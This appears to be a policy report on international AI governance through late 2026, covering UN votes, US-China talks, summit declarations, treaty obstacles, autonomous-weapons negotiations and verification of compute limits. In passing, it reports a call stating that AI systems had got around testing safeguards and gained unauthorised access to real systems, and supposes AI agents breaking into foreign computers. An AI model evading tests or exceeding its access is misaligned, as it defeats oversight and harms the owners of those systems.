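The agreement of 2024 had broken down before the Geneva meeting. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the American mission, said the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate. She also said Washington would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian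 governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members opaquely. António Guterres in effect answered that complaint, saying the UN had picked the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

The World AI Cooperation Organization is a stronger institution than the UN dialogue because it is a permanent body with its own members. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and a year later it had 29 signatories. It is based in China, whose government has presented it mainly as a way to share technology, train people and coordinate rules, with particular attention to developing countries. These activities would not by themselves restrain a developer of frontier models.

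The organisation has only 29 signatories, compared with the UN's 193 members, but its permanent office allows it to keep working between summits. Its offer may also attract countries that feel shut out of American technology. The US government's AI plan, published in the same month as Li's proposal, called for countering Chinese influence in international AI bodies. The United States is therefore unlikely to join, which makes the organisation a poor place to negotiate limits that both China and the United States would accept.

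The United States and China also hold their own talks on AI. Their officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

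An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, the first government could quickly explain that the intrusion was an accident, and the second would be less likely to treat it as an attack. The channel does not oblige either government to prevent such accidents.

The United States and China disagreed about wider cooperation that same month. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that at the UN Security Council the American representative rejected global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, while China asked for limits and close cooperation. China's representative, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. Trump told the UN that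 the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. But he agreed to talk to China directly, so his government seems to object mostly to holding such talks at the UN.

The record on nuclear weapons fits this reading. In its session that began in September 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against. The United States had accepted a similar principle with China a year earlier, but it changed presidents in between, so its vote could reflect new policy as much as a dislike of the forum.

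### How the summits moved away from safety

The AI summits have produced declarations, which are weaker than a treaty or a permanent body. The declarations are still informative because the same governments met four times in a little over two years, and what they were willing to sign changed.

Britain hosted the first global AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began leading an international report on AI safety.

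At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer had suitable safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. China sent a delegation but did not sign the ministers' statement.

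Governments did not agree on any thresholds at the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. The final statement dealt mainly with jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

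Both countries soon dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute that month, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 drew the most support, with 88 countries and international organisations endorsing its declaration, this time including all three of the United States, China and Britain. Secure and trustworthy AI is only one of the subjects the declaration covers, alongside access to computing power, training, science and economic growth. The initiatives attached to it are voluntary. Barrett's work on treaties gives a reason not to put much weight on the number of endorsers.

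People who worry most about frontier AI see this as a retreat. Organisers of the later summits could answer that a few dozen mostly rich countries had no right to set the agenda for everyone. Limited access to advanced AI already affects people in many of the countries that came to New Delhi, while the loss of control over a frontier model may never happen. That is a good reason to broaden the agenda, but it does not explain why the work on thresholds stopped, because governments could have pursued both.

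### The calls of autumn 2026

The Finnish-Norwegian *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* returned to the idea of thresholds in September 2026. Its signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called on companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also called on governments to report serious incidents to each other and help countries in every region obtain expertise and reliable evaluation. The proposed UN institution could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

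The Call commits leaders to less than its wording suggests. In it, they ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but testing remains voluntary unless a government passes a law requiring it, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution without saying when to start or where to negotiate.

The President of the Republic of Finland published a list of founding supporters with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two names on the list because its president and prime minister both signed. The other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Only eight of the EU's 27 members were founding supporters, and the Commission president's signature does not commit the others. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and Brazil were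 not on the list. The text remains open to new supporters, and more leaders have endorsed it since.

France has led its own appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security, which is also non-binding. Overlapping calls can make a wider range of governments feel involved, but can also let each government pick the text that commits it to the least.

The summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 moved the discussion towards the UN, but it only asked states to start negotiating a framework for managing the risks of AI. The outcome depends on whether UN members can agree on where and how to negotiate, and they disagreed about this the next day.

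### A divided vote at the UN

The General Assembly's Second Committee handles economic and development questions, and every UN member belongs to it. It approved a Russian draft about the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions and date the vote to 24 November, a day earlier than EconoTimes does.

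Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-wrote Russia's draft UN resolution on AI, which excluded military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. Its 13 points affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating the discussion of AI. They supported transferring technology to developing countries, protecting languages and cultures, and "digital sovereignty", roughly a state's control over its own networks and data. They also required respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

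The American delegation objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It did not name any, but it probably meant open-source AI, since Russia's own account of the negotiations mentions complaints that the text gave this too much prominence. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Britain pointed out that the text clearly lacked consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

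Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, gave a different explanation, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). He said some countries had objected to giving priority to developing countries and to the concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He also said Russia had removed the most disputed passages and had not meant to split the consensus on AI.

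Some evidence supports the objectors' claim that they were defending procedure. EU members had approved the scientific panel in February against American opposition. Norway, Canada and Australia had asked UN members in September to consider a new AI institution, and all three voted against the Russian draft in November. They are very unlikely to have opposed UN work on AI in general. Mexico, which voted for the draft, also asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

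Chumakov's explanation has some basis, though. China, India and Brazil had reasons to support a text about access and technology transfer, regardless of who wrote it. Cuba told the committee that developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. Rich countries could address that complaint at little cost, without accepting Russia's text.

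The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026 and had not voted by the start of the month. In committee, 58 percent of the countries that voted for or against the draft were in favour. The Assembly normally needs only a simple majority and ignores abstentions, so the draft would pass if governments voted the same way again. It would then become the UN's stated position without the support of the United States, the EU or Japan. The climate talks decide by consensus, and under that rule the draft would fail.

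The Assembly adopted its decisions on AI without a vote in 2024 and August 2025. Two countries voted against a text in February 2026, and 57 voted against a Russian draft in the committee that November. These figures do not measure a steady decline in goodwill, because the texts were different and a Russian draft is more likely to be put to a vote. Still, governments now vote on AI by bloc. The United States was nearly alone in its opposition in February, but most of its allies joined it in November, when the draft concerned the panel and the dialogue that governments had created by consensus fifteen months before.

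Military AI has fared no better. According to 72news.ru, UN members have put off their discussion of how to regulate AI-based weapons until 2028.

### Which texts the United States and China have joined

The United States and China have both supported several texts on AI, none of them binding. They agreed most often in 2024 and earlier. Since then, usually only one of them has joined an agreement, or neither has. The main exceptions are the New Delhi declaration and their own dialogue.

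| Text | Form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty, binding once in force on those that ratify | Signed | Not signed |
| US-led Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Non-binding | Led it | Co-sponsored |
| China-led Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Non-binding | Supported | Led it |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Non-binding | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
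| Assembly vote on the scientific panel, February 2026 | Appointment of a UN body | Against | For |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Permanent organisation | Outside | Founder |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Bilateral talks | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Non-binding | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Non-binding | Joined | Did not join |
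| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Non-binding | Refused | Joined |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Non-binding | Joined | Joined |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Non-binding | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| Russian draft in the Second Committee, November 2026 | Non-binding, awaiting the full Assembly | Against | For |

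## What stands in the way of a binding agreement on AI?

The texts on AI that both the United States and China have accepted require them to give up almost nothing. A binding agreement on frontier AI would limit something both governments want. Other obstacles are the companies that own the technology, the many countries that want more AI, disagreement about the danger, and the rules for adopting and ratifying treaties.

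### Rivalry and relative gains

Rivals often refuse limits because they doubt the other side would comply. But even when a government expects both sides to keep a deal and expects to gain from it, it may still refuse because its rival would gain more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains.

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the idea as a formula. A state's satisfaction with a deal is its own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival's gain exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state minds falling behind.

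Suppose a deal is worth 2 to one country and 5 to the other. The first country's satisfaction is 2 − 3k, where k is the weight it gives to the gap of 3 between their gains. It accepts if it cares only about its own gain (k = 0), but if k is 1, its satisfaction is −1 and it refuses. If the other country hands over 1 unit, the gains become 3 and 4, and the first country's satisfaction rises to 2 with k still at 1. An equal split would satisfy both countries whatever the value of k.

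Relative gains don't rule out a deal if the two sides know who would gain more and can share the gains. With frontier AI, the United States and China may be able to do neither. A joint pause might freeze the American lead, which China would dislike, or give Chinese firms time to catch up, which the United States would dislike. If each government expects the outcome it dislikes, both will refuse the pause. A payment in either direction would then make the deal look even worse to whoever paid.

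Relative gains are a greater obstacle because AI has only two main powers. Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains matter less when many states cooperate, because a state that falls behind one partner can gain on others. Having so few frontier AI powers makes free riding easier to prevent, but it also makes each government more sensitive to the other's share. Robert Powell argued in the same year that states care about the gap mainly when the one ahead could use it to threaten the other. On that view, sensitivity to the gap (k) is high for AI because both governments expect a lead to bring military power.

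Their own documents support this but also give other reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It also complained that international bodies too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The complaint about regulation would apply even if China had no AI industry. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), adds that the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home.

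In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government called for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that refers mainly to American export controls on advanced chips. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that these controls undermined cooperation. China's public position is more favourable to an agreement, but its terms would require the United States to give up its main means of staying ahead. Neither government's documents prove what its leaders would accept in private.

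People who think rivals can still agree point to the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. The American government accepted the lower number partly because it had more bombers and could fit more warheads on each missile. But Congress worried about relative gains, and asked that no later treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

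These agreements show that enemies can accept unequal terms when both fear the alternative. They are weaker evidence that the United States and China would do so now. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons, and neither side had much hope of a lasting lead. The American government believes it has such a lead in AI and wants to keep it. The freeze also did not limit warheads, so both sides kept adding them. An AI agreement that limited the number of chips but not what developers could do with them might fail in a similar way.

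### Companies

A treaty on frontier AI would mostly limit private firms, whereas American and Soviet negotiators were limiting weapons that their own governments owned. These firms hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail, so a government may have to ask them where to set a limit. If the firms say a rule is unworkable, officials can't easily tell whether that is true. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that the institutions created after the Second World War were not equipped for this.

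Nobody has yet negotiated a treaty that limits frontier models, so the evidence on lobbying comes from domestic law. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does not class such models as high-risk by default, but it requires developers of the most capable ones to test them and report serious incidents. The company seems to have got part of what it wanted. Wilkinson and colleagues think that industry pressure also contributed to the EU's later shift from safety towards competitiveness. They also mention fear of American retaliation and worries about growth, and the effects of these three factors are hard to separate.

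Companies can also make the rivalry worse. Roberts and colleagues report that some industry figures have used talk of an arms race to ask for more public money and less domestic regulation. A government that believes them becomes less willing to accept limits, which gives its rival more reason to race.

Some international bodies include company representatives. In July 2026 the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission has no members from civil society or universities, and that the American and Chinese governments are absent. The commission cannot make rules, so its membership matters less than it would in a treaty negotiation.

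*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the texts contain and how to carry them out, even where companies take part. Its evidence ends in mid-2025 and concerns non-binding commitments, which companies had little reason to resist. But states do control access to their markets. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in those markets. This condition would put real pressure on firms if the EU adopted it, but it would do little to stop a developer from training a dangerous model for its own use or for its government.

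### Access before limits

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to restrain. Many developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China, and Wilkinson and colleagues say these countries prioritize computing power, data and infrastructure over rules of their own. The World Bank argues in its summary of the *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that they don't need to build huge general-purpose models but need to adapt AI to local languages and institutions and develop skills. A treaty that only set limits would offer them little and might make chips or openly available models harder to get, so they have a reason to withhold support until they get something in return.

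Before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The published result combines rich and poor governments, so it doesn't show how far they differ. Still, developing countries are a large majority of UN members, and the result fits what they have asked for elsewhere.

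Countries need technical capacity to keep AI safe, so those that ask for it are not necessarily neglecting safety. According to Global Issues, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. A country without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has broken into one of its banks, and it could hardly carry out a treaty duty to report serious incidents.

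Money could overcome much of this obstacle, as it did for the ozone treaty through the Multilateral Fund. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but that the declaration from Bridgetown lists no donors. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Bridgetown also suggested that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. Poorer governments have reason to doubt such plans, since climate donors in Antalya promised the Adaptation Fund only a small part of its target.

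Middle powers have mixed interests too. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that anxiety about access to frontier technology had made these countries less willing to support strict rules, citing Britain's preference for innovation over regulation. This has since become less true of some of them. By 20 November, 32 states had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models, up from 20 at its launch. Signing is easy, but governments that cared only about access would have had no reason to do it.

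### Disagreement over risks and words

Even governments that want rules may disagree about which dangers the rules should address. Roberts and colleagues describe a division between scholars who focus on threats to human existence and others who want to address harms such as discrimination first. Negotiators could include both in one treaty, but each addition gives more governments a reason to object.

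Vague words in a non-binding text can hide differences between countries. All members of the G20, a group of large economies, support fairness in AI. In the EU, as Roberts and colleagues explain, fairness has meant banning certain kinds of facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits technology that recognises people's ethnicity. A binding treaty has to be more precise, because governments will want to know what they must do. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO on the recommended policy tools.

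Some officials hope for agreement on measurements before agreement on rules. Bilel Jamoussi, a senior official at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, told a Geneva audience that technical standards were the most practical place to start. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for comparing the performance of general-purpose models. A state-backed Chinese academy now leads work to turn it into a testing system, according to Stokel-Walker, who points out that whoever writes the tests decides what counts as safe. Relative gains can therefore matter in technical work too. A shared test can measure how capable a model is, but governments would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

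### Forums, consensus and ratification

A government that expects an unfavourable result in one forum can take its proposal to another. For AI, the forums include the UN, the Council of Europe, China's new organisation, the summits and several groups of rich countries. Natorski finds it paradoxical that there are hundreds of frameworks and guides, yet only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important ones. Large countries can attend all the forums and favour the one where they have most influence, while small delegations cannot attend everything.

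The Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001, but Russia never joined and later led a push for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Roberts and colleagues expect the Council's AI convention to meet similar resistance from states that had no part in drafting it. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July 2026 that genuinely binding global frameworks on AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

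Having several forums can also help, because they let willing states get around a veto. In the 1990s, talks on landmines under the consensus rule produced only weak limits, so Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. They signed the treaty in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European members have recently left because of threats from Russia. The ban still greatly reduced the use of mines and the trade in them. A similar treaty on frontier AI would achieve much less without the countries where companies build the models.

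The American constitution adds another hurdle, because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, but this fell short of two thirds and the convention failed, even though its supporters said it would have required no change in American law. The Senate approves treaties when both parties support them, as it did with the missile treaty of 1987, by 93 votes to 5.

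A US president can sometimes join an international agreement without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress approved the missile freeze of 1972 by ordinary majorities in both houses, and President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a vote. His successor withdrew from it the same way. A rival country deciding whether to give up an AI programme would probably want a commitment that is harder to reverse.

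### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have faced these obstacles longest in talks on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that such a weapon, once a person has activated it, can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus.

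Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, which took place in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of experts took over in 2017. When members considered limits on these weapons at their 2021 review conference, the United States, Russia and others resisted, and the conference sent the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In 2023 members asked the experts to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

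One difficulty was defining autonomous weapons. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition that covered only weapons nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such weapons, so a ban on them would restrict those armies little. By March 2026 the experts' draft covered systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and it required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The chair said then that consensus was hard to reach even on non-binding elements. The group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told delegates preparing the next review conference (UN, 2026). Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said that the United States and Russia had weakened the text beforehand.

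By August, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to back a call for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, members had several proposals before them, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports:

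- the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol;
- the United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement;
- Britain, Germany and France proposed negotiations that would leave the legal form open, according to a campaigner at Human Rights Watch.

The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough to govern autonomous weapons. The Red Cross replied that this law does not sufficiently address the weapons' specific risks.

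Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block the agenda. A similar Russian objection in 2024 forced members to hold their yearly meeting informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) recounts.

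The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have until 2028 and will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

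Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). If all of them were members, they would have won under a two-thirds rule like the ozone treaty's, which would require 86 of 128 votes. Other counts are lower. The American broadcaster NPR found at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, so a vote might have failed on the details.

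A majority vote would not have bound the states that lost it, because each state chooses whether to join a protocol. The consensus rule allowed the United States and Russia to delay everyone else, but it did not cause their unwillingness to be bound. Some observers now want governments to negotiate outside the convention, as they did with landmines, but governments would still have to choose between a strong treaty and one that includes the main military powers.

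### Which obstacles would remain

In 2024, Roberts and colleagues divided the barriers into two kinds. They called geopolitical competition a first-order problem, because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. They called badly functioning international institutions a second-order problem that makes the first harder to solve. They considered both serious but "not insurmountable", and recommended strengthening existing institutions and the links between them.

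Wilkinson and colleagues also begin with the rivalry between the United States and China and then turn to weak institutions, but they give more weight to the gap between private companies and governments. They think coordination is now nearly impossible without a crisis. The two papers agree on the main obstacle, but the later one is more pessimistic about removing it. Both rely on judgement about events, since nobody has measured how much each barrier contributes.

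If the UN decided by majority vote, it could adopt a treaty that the United States and China would not join. Generous funding would bring in more developing countries but would not change either country's position. Shared definitions would help, but even after the weapons experts agreed on a text in September, members could not agree in November to negotiate a binding treaty.

If the United States and China wanted the same limits, they could sign a bilateral treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. They would not need UN consensus and would have to agree on definitions only with each other. Roberts and colleagues thought that an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few countries can develop the most advanced AI. Developing countries could reasonably object that others had again made the rules without them, but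 they could not prevent the agreement.

The rivalry is therefore the main obstacle, though ending it would not guarantee a treaty. An American president who wanted to limit frontier AI together with China would still have to persuade two thirds of the Senate or use a weaker legal form. Companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the technology would also lobby over the terms.

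## Could states check that others keep an AI agreement?

Even if the United States and China both wanted limits on frontier AI, each would want evidence that the other was keeping to them. Governments have decades of practice at this kind of checking, called verification, with nuclear weapons. They also verify climate commitments, though less than people might expect.

### Emissions reports under the Paris Agreement

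Each member of the Paris Agreement works out its own emissions. For most sources, officials multiply the amount of an activity, such as the tonnes of coal burned in power plants, by the emissions they expect from each unit. The results go into a national inventory, which the government sends to the UN with a transparency report every two years. More than 100 countries had submitted their first reports by 15 April 2025, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports*. Together they produced about 75 percent of the world's emissions in 2020, but their data included nothing later than 2022. The next reports are due by 31 December 2026, although UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* notes that the least developed countries and small island states may submit theirs at their discretion. The United States has left the agreement and does not have to submit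 a second report.

Independent experts then review each report. More than 300 of them completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. Reviewers check whether a country followed the reporting rules, but are not allowed to judge whether its target is ambitious enough. If a country's target depends on conditions, such as receiving foreign finance, UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) tells reviewers to let the country decide whether those conditions have been met. The agreement's compliance committee can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reports if the country consents, but the criteria for these were still under discussion in May 2026. A country can miss its target and still meet the agreement's requirements if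 it reports the miss accurately.

National emissions reports are most accurate for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, because governments know roughly how much fuel people burn. In 2022 the IPCC put the uncertainty in global emissions at about 8 percent either way for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, 30 percent for methane and 60 percent for nitrous oxide. Much methane leaks from wells, pipes and landfills where nobody measures it. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the energy sector emitted about 70 percent more methane than governments had reported.

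Satellites can find large methane leaks without a country's permission, though they miss many small ones. The UN Environment Programme uses satellite data to alert governments and companies to leaks. It reported in 2024 that about 1 percent of some 1,200 alerts had received a reply, so better detection did not by itself lead to repairs.

Air measurements have also exposed a breach of the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. An AI agreement could not rely on this method, because training a model releases nothing distinctive that a foreign monitoring station could detect.

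### What an AI agreement would have to check

An agreement on frontier AI might require governments to make sure that their developers:

- keep training runs below an agreed size;
- test models for dangerous abilities before release;
- report serious incidents;
- protect models from theft.

Training runs are the easiest of these to check from outside, because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task in two. A state has to show that it has described its declared large-scale computing accurately, and that it has no other large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would do so wherever its rivals' checks were weakest. A 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run in a known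 data centre therefore does little good if a hidden data centre has only a 10 percent chance of being found.

### Finding the chips

Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to the data centre. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival.

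No international register of this kind exists. The research organisation Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15 percent of the chips to particular data centres, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner and leave about a million unaccounted for.

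Whether a million missing chips matter depends on how many a forbidden run needs. Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Both figures are assumptions. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish the run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts. A million such chips could do 34 of these runs at once, although nobody has shown that the missing chips are in secret data centres.

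The United States has begun to track chips more closely, but only to enforce its own export controls. In 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips. The Senate's annual defence bill includes a version of the act, but it had not yet become law when Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* was written. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that in November President Trump ordered his third crackdown of the year on suspected illegal transfers of Nvidia chips to China, so existing records miss some of them. China is also trying to build its own chip industry, and the more chips it makes, the less other countries can learn from foreign suppliers' sales records.

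Satellite images can help find large data centres, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. In one test, a computer program using such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as the smallest size that can be detected reliably. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

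Electricity records can reveal a large, steady demand for power, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. Investigators would also need help from the local electricity company. Images and power records both exist today and can suggest that a site is a data centre, but they do not show what its chips are computing.

### Why a fixed limit does not last

The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set very different limits. Two would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one would prohibit those above 10²⁵, and the strictest those above 10²⁴. With the same assumptions about chips, the limits correspond to these data centres:

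| Limit on a training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 289,000 | 405 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | 28,900 | 41 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,890 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 289 | 0.4 megawatts |

Satellite images would therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ but not one of 10²⁵.

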